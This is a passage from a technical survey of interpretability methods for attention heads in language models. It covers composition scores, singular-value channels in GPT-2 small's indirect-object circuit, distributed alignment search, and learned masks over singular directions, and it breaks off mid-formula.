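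The main objection is that a head may have more than one function. The induction heads in this circuit usually help to continue a repeated sequence, but here they supply a position to the inhibition heads, so their label describes only part of what they do. The part of a head that matters may also be far smaller than the whole head. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) treats each coordinate of a head's output, before the output matrix, as a separate neuron. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, changing between 1 and 64 of these neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total, was usually enough to make the model carry out a task that the prompt had not asked for. The neurons that can trigger a behaviour may not be the ones the model normally uses for it, but the result shows that patching a whole head may change much that is irrelevant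 to the task. Such small units are also harder to select. Even with gradients corrected as in RelP, some of the neurons that Ernst and colleagues expected to help most turned out to be harmful.

An edge between whole components also doesn't show what information passes between them. For example, an edge from an inhibition head to a name mover's query shows only that the head affects the query. To tell the name signal from the position signal, Wang and colleagues had to guess what the two signals might be and then build extra sets of prompts to separate them. Even then, they could not fully say what the position signal was. When they patched the inhibition heads with outputs from sentences that had a longer opening, the logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57. They took this as a sign that the heads transmit the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than their absolute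 positions in the text.

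## Finding the subspaces between heads from the weights

Patching requires new prompts to test each guess about what one head sends to another. One head can send information directly to another only where the directions it writes overlap with the directions the other reads, and researchers can look for that overlap in the weights without running the model.

### Splitting a head's matrix into pieces

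Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For the OV matrix of a head in GPT-2 small, the sum is

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k \, u_k v_k^\top .$$

The $v_k$ are 64 mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, and so are the $u_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are non-negative numbers in decreasing order. Given an input $x$, piece $k$ multiplies the dot product $v_k^\top x$ by $\sigma_k$ and outputs that multiple of $u_k$. Each piece therefore reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

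A QK matrix splits in the same way, but the head reads both directions of each piece, one at the destination token and one at the source token:

$$S_{ds} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k \,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s).$$

A piece raises the score when the two dot products are large and have the same sign. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses this formula to build a general account of attention, in which information passes between two tokens when together they activate a pair of directions in the QK matrix and an input direction of the OV matrix.

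### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for how strongly an earlier head can feed a later one. Let $W$ be the OV matrix of the earlier head and $R$ the matrix through which the later head reads. For V-composition $R$ is the later head's OV matrix, for K-composition its QK matrix, and for Q-composition the transpose of its QK matrix. The composition score is

$$C(R, W) = \frac{\lVert R W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F} ,$$

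where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head ignores everything the earlier one can write, and it cannot exceed 1. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score of random matrices of the same shape. Apart from the induction pair, most pairs of heads in their two-layer model came out below that baseline.

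A forum post, *formalizing composition*, rewrites the top of this fraction in terms of singular directions. If $r_i$ are the input directions of $R$, with singular values $\rho_i$, and $w_j$ are the output directions of $W$, with singular values $\sigma_j$, then

$$C(R,W)^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \rho_i^2 \sigma_j^2 \,(r_i^\top w_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j} \rho_i^2 \sigma_j^2} .$$

The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines over all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions, so it is poorly suited to finding a single strong match among thousands of irrelevant pairs.

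A constructed example shows how poorly the score between whole heads detects a shared direction. The writer and the reader each have 64 directions with equal singular values. They share exactly one direction, and the other 63 on each side are random. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, so two unrelated heads score $\sqrt{1/768} \approx 0.036$. With the shared direction, one of the 4,096 cosines is 1, which raises the score only to about 0.039. When the shared piece of the writer is scored alone against the whole reader, the average covers just 64 cosines, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, so the score is $\sqrt{1/64} = 0.125$. Each of the writer's other pieces still scores about 0.036.

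With random matrices, even the rise from 0.036 to 0.039 would be noticeable, because the scores of random pairs differ by only about 1%. But the scores of trained heads differ for many reasons unrelated to the match in question. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) lists several: the score gives extra weight to directions with large singular values, the norms of the matrices vary from layer to layer, and a routine simplification of the weights changes the scores substantially.

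### One- and two-dimensional channels in GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues computed whole-matrix scores for GPT-2 small and found that pairs of heads known to interact in the indirect object circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split the earlier head's OV matrix into pieces and scored each piece against the later head.

A head's pieces are numbered from 0 in order of singular value, so piece 8.6.2 is the third-largest piece of inhibition head 8.6. Its score with the query side of name mover 9.9 was 5 standard deviations above the average for 8.6's pieces. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece. The duplicate token head 3.0 feeds the values of inhibition head 7.9 mainly through two pieces, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which separated repeated tokens from unrepeated ones quite well on long sequences of random tokens. A channel between two heads can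 therefore be as narrow as one or two dimensions out of 768.

To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value to zero, rebuilt the value and output matrices, and ran the model on indirect object prompts. They measured the inhibition score, which is the attention weight that head 9.9 puts on "Mary" minus the weight it puts on the first "John". Removing the best-scoring piece from a single inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7 to 14%, though editing head 7.3 alone had little effect.

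These drops are modest, but each edit left the other three inhibition heads intact. A harsher edit kept only one piece in each inhibition head and removed the other 63. Keeping the best-scoring pieces lowered the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping the pieces with the largest singular values lowered it to 0.04. So four of the 256 pieces preserved close to half of the effect, but the size of the singular values didn't help identify them.

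### Steering a name mover along one direction

A piece writes along a line, so an experimenter can set its output to any point on that line. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of inhibition head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that piece 8.10.1 writes, using 100 prompts for each order of the names. Scaling it one way turned head 9.9's attention away from the first name in the sentence, whichever name that was, and scaling it the other way turned attention away from the second. Random heads and pieces outside the channel had no such effect.

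The replacement vector came from the weights and contained nothing about Mary or John, so the direction must carry a position signal that works for any pair of names. This agrees with the patching results of Wang and colleagues, in which reversing the position affected the logit difference more than reversing the name did. Steering also worked one step earlier in the circuit. Merullo and colleagues changed which name head 9.9 avoided by adding or subtracting a vector at one of the first two names. The vector lay in the plane written by 3.0.1 and 3.0.2.

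The model's answer changed along with the attention. Patching the inhibition channels between minimally different prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference and made the model switch names in 35% of cases. These channels were read off the weights without any training, yet the results came fairly close to the 111.5% and 45.1% that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had reported for a single direction optimised for the purpose by gradient descent.

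GPT-2 small also uses the inhibition heads outside this task. On ordinary web text they are most active in lists, where they attend from a comma back to items already mentioned. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, has a comparable arrangement. One piece of its inhibition head 6.6 dominates the signal to a name mover.

### The laundry-list task

Because of the behaviour in lists, Merullo and colleagues ran a test with more than two candidates. Each prompt names $N$ objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in shuffled order, so the model has to supply the missing one. They made 250 prompts for each $N$ from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows, and it tends to answer with the last item whether or not that is right.

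Scaling one direction was no longer enough to steer head 9.9, because it moved the head's attention to the first or last object but not reliably to those in between. Merullo and colleagues therefore varied the dominant directions of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together over a three-dimensional grid and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most at each point. The space divided into wedge-shaped regions, one for each position in the list. With around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up.

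They then set the three components to a region chosen according to the position of the right answer. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The model couldn't make this repair by itself, because the experimenters supplied the position of the answer. But the result shows that head 9.9 can pick out the right object if the channel holds the right value, and that the model often fails to put that value there. The crowding of the regions may explain why long lists are harder. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also lose accuracy as lists grow, though more slowly. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism is responsible.

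### Where splitting the matrix fails

The method did not detect K-composition. Merullo and colleagues scored the pieces of previous token head 4.11 against the keys of induction head 5.5, and no piece stood out, although path patching had shown that the induction heads depend on head 4.11. One possible explanation is that an induction head needs more information than one direction can carry. One direction is enough to mark the first or second name, but an induction head has to recognise which token came before, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, and that probably takes many directions at once.

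Yamagiwa and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, because their measure looks for broad overlap. They discard the singular values and compare only the 64-dimensional subspaces. The projection kernel of two subspaces is

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i ,$$

where $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, $\theta_2$ is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. It runs from 0 to 64, and random subspaces score about 5.3. In GPT-2 small, some of the highest values on the key side belong to links from previous token heads, including 4.11, to induction heads. For the constructed pair with one shared direction, however, the kernel would be only about 6.2. It finds broad channels well and has little power to find narrow ones, which makes it a complement to splitting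 the matrix.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers by several measures, and checked how well each ranking picked out heads with a known role. Their labels cover 36 of the 144 heads, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.25 on their measure of precision and recall. The composition score reached 0.265 and the projection kernel 0.395. The kernel also beat the composition score in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. It did less well on value links in GPT-2 small, where three other similarity measures were better.

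More generally, a high score between pieces shows that a connection exists, but only running the model shows which inputs activate it. Starting from piece 7.9.6 and looking only at weights, Merullo and colleagues could pick out much of the indirect object circuit by eye. But when they searched for pieces that feed the query of head 9.9, the strongest match was 8.3.0, from a head that Wang and colleagues had not included in the circuit. Removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Further experiments suggested that head 8.3 has a different function, attending to nouns that suit the verb. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it attends to "book", and it gave suitable nouns about 35% of its attention, against 5% for unsuitable ones. Steering with 8.3.0 had a small and inconsistent effect on head 9.9, raising its attention to the same tokens only from 9% to 12%.

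### Why singular directions might match features

SVD returns perpendicular directions for any matrix, including a random one, so finding pieces 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 doesn't show how the model represents position. The steering experiments are good evidence for those particular directions. Other researchers have found meaningful directions elsewhere. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, learned masks over singular directions and found several functions inside name mover 9.6. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and matches the five largest pieces of many heads to concepts. One head has separate directions for steel, paper and glass.

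Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why this should happen at all. They started with a network small enough that they could observe the features directly. Each token is a sum of features, $x = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its strength, often 0. The network has to recover the strengths from $x$, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella added one attention head and trained it to match a target score,

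$$S^{\text{target}}_{ds} = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \, f_i^{d} f_j^{s} ,$$

where $T_{ij}$ says how much attention should rise when the destination token has feature $i$ and the source token has feature $j$. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together, to reduce the error of both tasks.

The simplest run had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to respond to only one pair, $w_0$ at the destination and $w_1$ at the source. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, whose two singular directions lined up with $w_0$ and $w_1$. A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to respond to. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular directions, and the singular values increased with the sizes of the targets.

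A theorem explains the case of one pair. Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the features that can occur at the destination and $b_1, \dots, b_N$ those that can occur at the source, and let

$$\Sigma_a = \sum_i a_i a_i^\top, \qquad \Sigma_b = \sum_i b_i b_i^\top .$$

If the head should respond to $a_1$ paired with $b_1$, then the best QK matrix has rank one, with singular directions

$$u \propto \Sigma_a^{-1} a_1 , \qquad v \propto \Sigma_b^{-1} b_1 .$$

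These are whitened features, meaning features corrected for their overlap with the others. If two features in a plane are 60 degrees apart, the whitened version of the first is perpendicular to the second and therefore 30 degrees away from the first. A head that reads this direction responds to the first feature and not to the second, as the task requires, but a researcher who mistook the direction for the feature would be 30 degrees off. The theorem guarantees an exact match only when the features are spread evenly in all directions, because $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$ are then multiples of the identity matrix and the correction does not change the features' directions.

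When there are more features than dimensions, no matrix can in general give the chosen pair a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore train the head to imitate a target matrix that they have already built from the whitened features, and they prove that this matrix is the only optimum of the training. The target is reasonable, but the theorem does not derive it, so the proof assumes part of what it explains.

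Real features are unevenly spread. As a stand-in for the features of GPT-2 small, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella took the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders trained on its layers and measured their unevenness, which ranged from 10 to 55 on a scale where 0 is perfectly even. A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment, but only up to about 0.2 when both sides are equally uneven, so the case for GPT-2 relies on the toy model. When the toy model's frozen features were stretched to a similar degree, the average cosine between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75. This is weaker support than it looks, because each feature could match any of 10 perpendicular directions in a 10-dimensional space, and a random vector matched the same way would score about 0.6. Undoing the whitening, by multiplying each singular direction by $\Sigma_a$ or $\Sigma_b$, improved the match considerably,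 but in a real model this requires an estimate of how all the features overlap.

### Perpendicular directions and near-equal singular values

Singular directions must be perpendicular to one another, but a model with more features than dimensions cannot keep all its features perpendicular. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella argue that only the features used by the same head need to be. In the toy model, the features that the head responds to moved until they were perpendicular to all the rest, which crowded together in the remaining dimensions. This happened one pair at a time. In one run, the first singular direction settled on its feature by about step 1,500 of training. The second settled by about step 4,000, and then the second feature shifted abruptly. A third theorem explains why this happens. If overlap between features is penalized and one pair already matches the head, the penalty pushes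 the next pair towards perpendicular directions.

This answer works as long as a head has at least as many dimensions as features to respond to. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella also gave a five-dimensional head five to ten pairs of features. The pairs with the largest targets each kept their own singular direction, and the least important pairs all shared the last one. The head can't distinguish the features on that shared direction and may respond to a mixture of two pairs. Nobody knows how many features a typical head in a language model responds to. GPT-2 small also has 144 heads, all reading the same residual stream, while the toy model has only one.

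Near-equal singular values raise a different difficulty. Suppose that a head responds to two feature pairs equally strongly, so that $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$. Then

$$u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top = u_+ v_+^\top + u_- v_-^\top, \qquad u_\pm = \frac{u_1 \pm u_2}{\sqrt 2}, \quad v_\pm = \frac{v_1 \pm v_2}{\sqrt 2} .$$

The matrix can be split into the two features or into their sum and difference, and the weights give no reason to prefer either split. *formalizing composition* points out that there are infinitely many such choices. Exact ties rarely occur in trained weights, but when there is a near tie, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the directions a lot.

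Near ties between singular values are probably common, because the values decline slowly. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) measured the singular values of QK matrices in five models. In the median head of GPT-2 small, the largest piece accounts for only 5% of the sum of the squared singular values, and it takes 49 of the 64 pieces to reach 90%. The attention scores that the same heads produce on real text are far more concentrated. For a 256-token passage, two components account for 90% of the variation in the median head's scores. Lee concludes that the weights keep all the directions available and the text determines which few matter.

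Franco, Loughridge and Crovella do not address near ties, and their toy experiments avoid them. In the runs with several feature pairs, the targets are evenly spaced, for example 24, 21, 18 and 15, so the singular values stay apart. Giving several pairs the same target would test the objection. Until someone does, it is safer to group pieces with similar singular values and analyze the whole subspace they span, because that subspace stays nearly fixed even when the individual directions within it change.

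### Sparse attention as a testable prediction

No one has a list of a language model's true features to compare with its singular directions, but researchers can test for alignment indirectly. If each feature lies along its own singular direction, and a pair of tokens contains only a few of the features that a head responds to, then only a few of the 64 terms in the head's attention score should be large.

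Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, had already observed this in GPT-2 small. They looked at cases in which a head puts more than half of its attention on one token, discarded as many terms as possible whose sum was zero or less, and counted those that remained. There were usually 20 or fewer and often only two or three. The counts fit what the heads do:

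| Head | Role | Directions used |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | a broad set |
| 4.11 | Previous token | mainly one |
| 8.6 | Inhibition | about six |
| 9.9 | Name mover | a larger set, with some recurring often |

A head that checks whether two tokens are the same needs many directions, while one direction can be enough for a head that attends to the preceding position. For head 9.9, the size of a token's component along the 12 most frequent source directions cleanly separated names from other words. The scores were sparse even on ordinary text unrelated to the task.

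Franco and Crovella split the reading head's QK matrix, whereas Merullo and colleagues mostly split the writing head's OV matrix. Franco and Crovella also choose directions separately for each input, because the same head uses a completely different set when it is not attending strongly. This lets them trace a signal on a particular prompt back to the heads that wrote it.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella turned the observation into a test. Because softmax depends only on differences between scores, they decomposed the score of the attended token minus the average score of the others. With $c_k$ for the contribution of piece $k$, they measured sparsity by

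$$\frac{\left(\frac{1}{64}\sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{64}\sum_k c_k^2} ,$$

which is 1 when all contributions are equal in size and 1/64 when only one is not zero. They followed 12 heads in the indirect object circuit of Pythia-160M through training, using saved copies of the model. The contributions became sparser as training went on, much as in the toy model, though not in every head.

A matrix dominated by a few large singular values would produce sparse scores even without any alignment. To rule this out, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella randomly rotated the singular directions while keeping the singular values the same, and the sparsity disappeared. The largest contributions also often came from pieces with some of the smallest singular values. Similarly, the inhibition channels found by Merullo and colleagues were not their heads' largest pieces.

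In Pythia, one to four pieces typically added up to the full score difference, and the counts were also small for most of the heads examined in GPT-2 small. These counts somewhat overstate the sparsity, because a few large positive contributions can reach the total while many others, some of them negative, cancel out. The measure based on absolute values avoids this problem and shows the same trend.

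The rotation test is convincing evidence that training fits a head's singular directions to its inputs, but weaker evidence that each direction is a feature. A random rotation spreads a signal over all 64 directions, so almost any relation between weights and inputs would pass the test. If the true features were mixtures of the same three singular directions, the score would still have only about three large terms. Sparsity can therefore identify the small subspace a head uses on a given input, but not which directions within it the model uses as separate features.

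## Learning a subspace from the model's behaviour

Singular directions come from the weights alone, so they don't show which directions the model uses together as one variable. Researchers can also search for a subspace by optimisation, adjusting the subspace until changing the activations within it has the intended effect on the output. In the best-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS), they first state what information the subspace should carry.

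### Stating a hypothesis and testing it by swaps

The hypothesis is a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the ones before it. For indirect object identification, the model might have one intermediate variable, $Z$, which is "first" or "second" depending on which name is repeated. The output is then the other name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", $Z$ is "second" and the answer is "Mary".

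To test this, a researcher needs a donor prompt, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Alice handed a book to", where $Z$ is "first" and the answer is "Tom". If $Z$ in the original prompt is set to the donor's value, the causal model outputs "John". The researcher then replaces the part of the network's activation that supposedly holds $Z$ with the same part from the donor prompt, and checks whether the network also outputs "John". Since "John" is not the right answer to either prompt, this result is good evidence that the swapped part carries a position rather than a name.

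Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call such a swap an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with a result predicted in advance. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\, \text{network's answer after swap } n = \text{causal model's answer after swap } n \,\big],$$

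where the bracket is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't.

A well-chosen donor prompt can separate several hypotheses in one experiment. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave models small tables of people with their jobs and cities. The donor prompt asked for Alice's job, and the receiving prompt had a different table and asked for Bob's city. If the swapped activation carried the donor's answer, the model would output "doctor", Alice's job in the donor table. If it carried both the person and the question, the model would output "lawyer", her job in the new table. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B always gave Alice's city in the new table, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 83% of the time. The activation therefore specified which person's record to read, and the receiving prompt determined whether to report the job or the city.

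The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model $\mathcal{H}$ is a correct simplification of a complicated one $\mathcal{L}$, such as a neural network. Let $\tau$ translate the network's activations into values of the variables in $\mathcal{H}$. The simplification is exact if, for every input $x$ and every permitted intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big) .$$

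Causal abstraction requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating first and then intervening on the causal model. Constructive causal abstraction also requires each variable to have its own separate block of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network a variable is represented. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how closely the network meets the exact condition, but only for interventions whose values come from real inputs.

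*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because it starts with an algorithm and then searches for its location. Wang and colleagues did the reverse, first locating the 26 heads and then asking what each one did.

### Learning the rotation

Before DAS, researchers assigned each variable to a group of neurons and tried the possible groups one by one. Geiger and colleagues show with a two-neuron network why this can miss a variable that is present. The network computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

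$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2 ,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. The original input is (0, 1) and the donor input is (1, 1). Replacing the first input with the donor's should change the answer to "true". But if the researcher swaps $h_1$, the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays "false". Each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair back by 20 degrees separates them, and swapping the first rotated coordinate produces a sum of 1.88, as the hypothesis predicts.

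DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent. Let $a$ be an activation with $d$ entries on the original prompt and $a'$ the same activation on the donor prompt. The rotation is an orthogonal $d \times d$ matrix, and its first $k$ rows, $R_k$, span the subspace for the variable. The swap is

$$a^{*} = a + R_k^\top R_k \,(a' - a),$$

which takes the part inside the subspace from the donor and leaves the rest unchanged. With the network's weights frozen, training adjusts the rotation to minimise

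$$-\sum_{n} \log P\big(\hat{y}_n \mid a_n \leftarrow a_n^{*}\big),$$

where $\hat{y}_n$ is the answer that the causal model gives after swap $n$. If the hypothesis has several variables, each gets its own rows and possibly its own donor.

Geiger and colleagues first tested the method on a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The natural hypothesis has two variables, one for whether each pair's objects are equal. For this hypothesis, they found a rotation in the first layer with an IIA of 100%, while the best assignment to groups of neurons reached 73% and guessing would give 50%. The IIA stayed near 50% for a rival hypothesis, in which the network stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in one step. Both causal models solve the task, so the network's ordinary answers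 couldn't have distinguished them. However, these accuracies were measured on the data used to learn the rotations, which favours rotation because it is the more flexible method.

A second experiment shows that even a perfect IIA can be misread. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of the language model BERT that predicts whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They looked for a subspace that encodes whether the first word implies the second, and a 256-dimensional one again gave an IIA of 100%. But another rotation, learned within that subspace, split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace therefore stored the two words, and a later step had to compute the relation between them. The same check found no such split in the equality network.

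They also ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were far larger than the 16-dimensional input. Geiger and colleagues describe this as evidence that DAS cannot create new behaviour out of random structure, but the result supports that claim only for networks with small hidden layers. With enough dimensions, DAS can find a random direction that happens to have the desired effect.

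DAS also requires the researcher to choose the layer and the number of dimensions $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a variant that removes the need to choose $k$ by learning the boundaries of each subspace as a soft mask along with the rotation.

The need for a complete causal model is harder to remove. Few people could write one down for ordinary language modelling, though they might be confident about one variable in it, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) presents a method that needs only the variable. It learns a mask over the neurons in one attention or MLP layer, so that the remaining neurons give similar outputs when the variable has the same value and dissimilar outputs otherwise. Those neurons are then ablated to see what the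 model can no longer do. In a one-layer transformer trained to compute $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113, both this method and Boundless DAS indicated that the model calculates the two squares rather than the equivalent product $(a+b)(a-b)$. The weaker hypothesis comes with a weaker test, because ablation can show that the neurons matter but not what happens when the variable takes another value.

### A learned subspace where hand-built directions failed

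A simpler way to get a direction is to average a model's activations over each of two kinds of prompt and subtract one average from the other. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared this difference of means with DAS in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. "Mental space" is a linguist's term for a context, such as a belief, a memory or a picture, in which things may differ from reality. In a typical prompt, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, and the prompt then mentions the cup again. Steele, Wen and Han looked for a subspace that determines which context the model reads the colour from.

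In Qwen2.5-3B, they swapped part of the activation at the object's name in layer 34 of 36 and counted how often the answer changed to the colour in the painting, on prompts not used in training:

| Subspace swapped | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| Difference of means | 58.3% |
| DAS, one dimension | 88.3% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 96.7% |
| DAS, four dimensions | 100% |

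Over three random seeds, the difference of means averaged 59%, a random direction 56% and the one-dimensional learned subspace 96%. In Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, one learned dimension changed every answer, compared with 58% and 70% for the simpler directions. Steele and colleagues attribute the high baseline to the painting's colour leaking through whichever direction they swap, and count only the margin above it as evidence. Adding the hand-built direction to the residual stream, instead of swapping along it, also did no better than adding random directions.

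DAS should have some advantage because it trains on nearly the same score that the table reports. Testing the learned subspace in contexts it was not trained on is more informative. Steele and colleagues trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one type of context, such as "If things were different", and applied it unchanged to contexts involving beliefs, dreams and the past. It changed 81 to 85% of answers in Qwen, compared with 28 to 38% for a random subspace of the same size.

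They conclude that the subspace selects a context and is separate from the value stored there. The swaps don't fully establish this. The prompts use only four colours, so a four-dimensional subspace could encode the colour itself, and swapping in the donor's colour could also change answers in every type of context. Steele and colleagues report some evidence against this explanation. They find that a single direction distinguishes reality from a film for properties such as height and material, with no colour in the prompt. But that result comes from a classifier, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

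### Masks over singular directions

DAS can choose any subspace. Another approach keeps the singular directions and learns which of them a task needs. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi do this for every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

The biases in GPT-2's queries, keys and values are the first obstacle, because singular value decomposition applies only to a matrix. Ahmad and colleagues put a constant 1 in front of every input vector and move the biases into an extra row and column. With $b_Q$ and $b_K$ for the query and key biases, written as rows, the QK matrix becomes

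$$\begin{pmatrix} b_Q b_K^\top & b_Q W_K^\top \\ W_Q b_K^\top & W_Q W_K^\top \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by the extended vectors of the two tokens gives the exact dot product of query and key. This matrix still has rank 64. The extended OV matrix has rank 65, and the input and output matrices of each MLP layer get the same treatment.

Each singular direction then receives a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, piece $k$ reads a mixture of its input $x$ on the original prompt and its input $x'$ on a contrast prompt:

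$$\sum_k \sigma_k \, u_k v_k^\top \big( m_k x + (1 - m_k)\, x' \big).$$

In the QK matrices, masking simply shrinks the piece, since mixing in a second set of scores before the softmax could produce misleading attention. Training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p_m\big) + \lambda \sum_k m_k ,$$

where $p$ is the original model's output distribution and $p_m$ that of the masked model. The first term preserves the output and the second removes directions. Unlike DAS, this needs no causal model, only prompts and contrast prompts.

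The results for three tasks are below. In the gender task, the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. "Same answer" is the share of prompts on which the masked and original models make the same prediction.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
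| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues call the effect on performance minimal, which is fair for the gender task. On the indirect-object task, accuracy falls by nine points and almost a quarter of the answers change. On the greater-than task, two in three answers change. Each question in that task has many correct answers, so the masked model may often have picked a different valid year, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure.

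The selection is also larger than one might think from the percentages. GPT-2 small has roughly 37,000 directions across both matrices of every head and every MLP layer. If the 8.7% applies to this total, the mask keeps about 3,200 directions, nearly as many as the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit contain. The mask spreads them over more components and includes the MLP layers that the earlier circuit left out, but the gain is in selecting finer units rather than in keeping fewer directions. The learned selection did preserve the output much better than random directions or those with the largest singular values.

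Name mover 9.6 is the paper's main example of one head with several functions. Ahmad and colleagues assign a role to three of its directions:

- Direction 1 responds to the first token of the text, 20 to 25 times more strongly than to any other.
- Direction 7 separates names, with an average activation of +3.5, from words for actions such as "went" and "gave", with an average of −4.4.
- Direction 28 responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one prompt "Kevin" scored 5.2 and then 2.1.

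These descriptions are based on which tokens activate a direction. They don't show what the head does with the result, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated causes from correlations. Directions 7 and 28 both pick out names, so they may be two parts of one function. Direction 1 is probably not specific to the task, since other heads have a similar one. The causal evidence is better in the gender task, where scaling directions that favour "he" or "she" reversed the model's choice of pronoun every time.

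The mask can only keep or discard the directions that the decomposition supplies, and cannot rotate them. If a variable lies diagonally between two singular directions, the mask has to keep both. This restriction is also a safeguard, because the directions were fixed before anyone looked at the task, and the optimiser adjusts only one number for each. In DAS, a single direction in a 768-dimensional stream has 767 adjustable numbers.

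### Splitting the space without a hypothesis

Both methods depend on a task chosen in advance. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) try to divide the whole residual stream into subspaces using only its activations on ordinary text.

They start from the fact that many features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it isn't any other word, and if a sentence's subject is Alice, it isn't Bob. Such a group of features acts like one variable with many possible values. As in superposition, features within a group can share overlapping directions with little interference, but features from different groups can occur together, so their directions should be perpendicular. Huang and Hahn trained a network with 12 dimensions and two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features, and found that directions from different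 groups became perpendicular while directions within a group overlapped.

Their method for finding the groups, neighbour distance minimisation, relies on a geometric consequence. Suppose that one group has three features in the horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis. Seen from above, every activation falls on one of three lines, so it has close neighbours. Seen from the side, the groups mix and the points spread over the whole plane. The correct division is the one in which points lie closest to their neighbours. Huang and Hahn rotate the activations with an orthogonal matrix $R$, cut the rotated coordinates into $S$ blocks, and minimise

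$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \operatorname{dist}\big( \hat{a}_n^{(s)}, \hat{a}_{n^*}^{(s)} \big),$$

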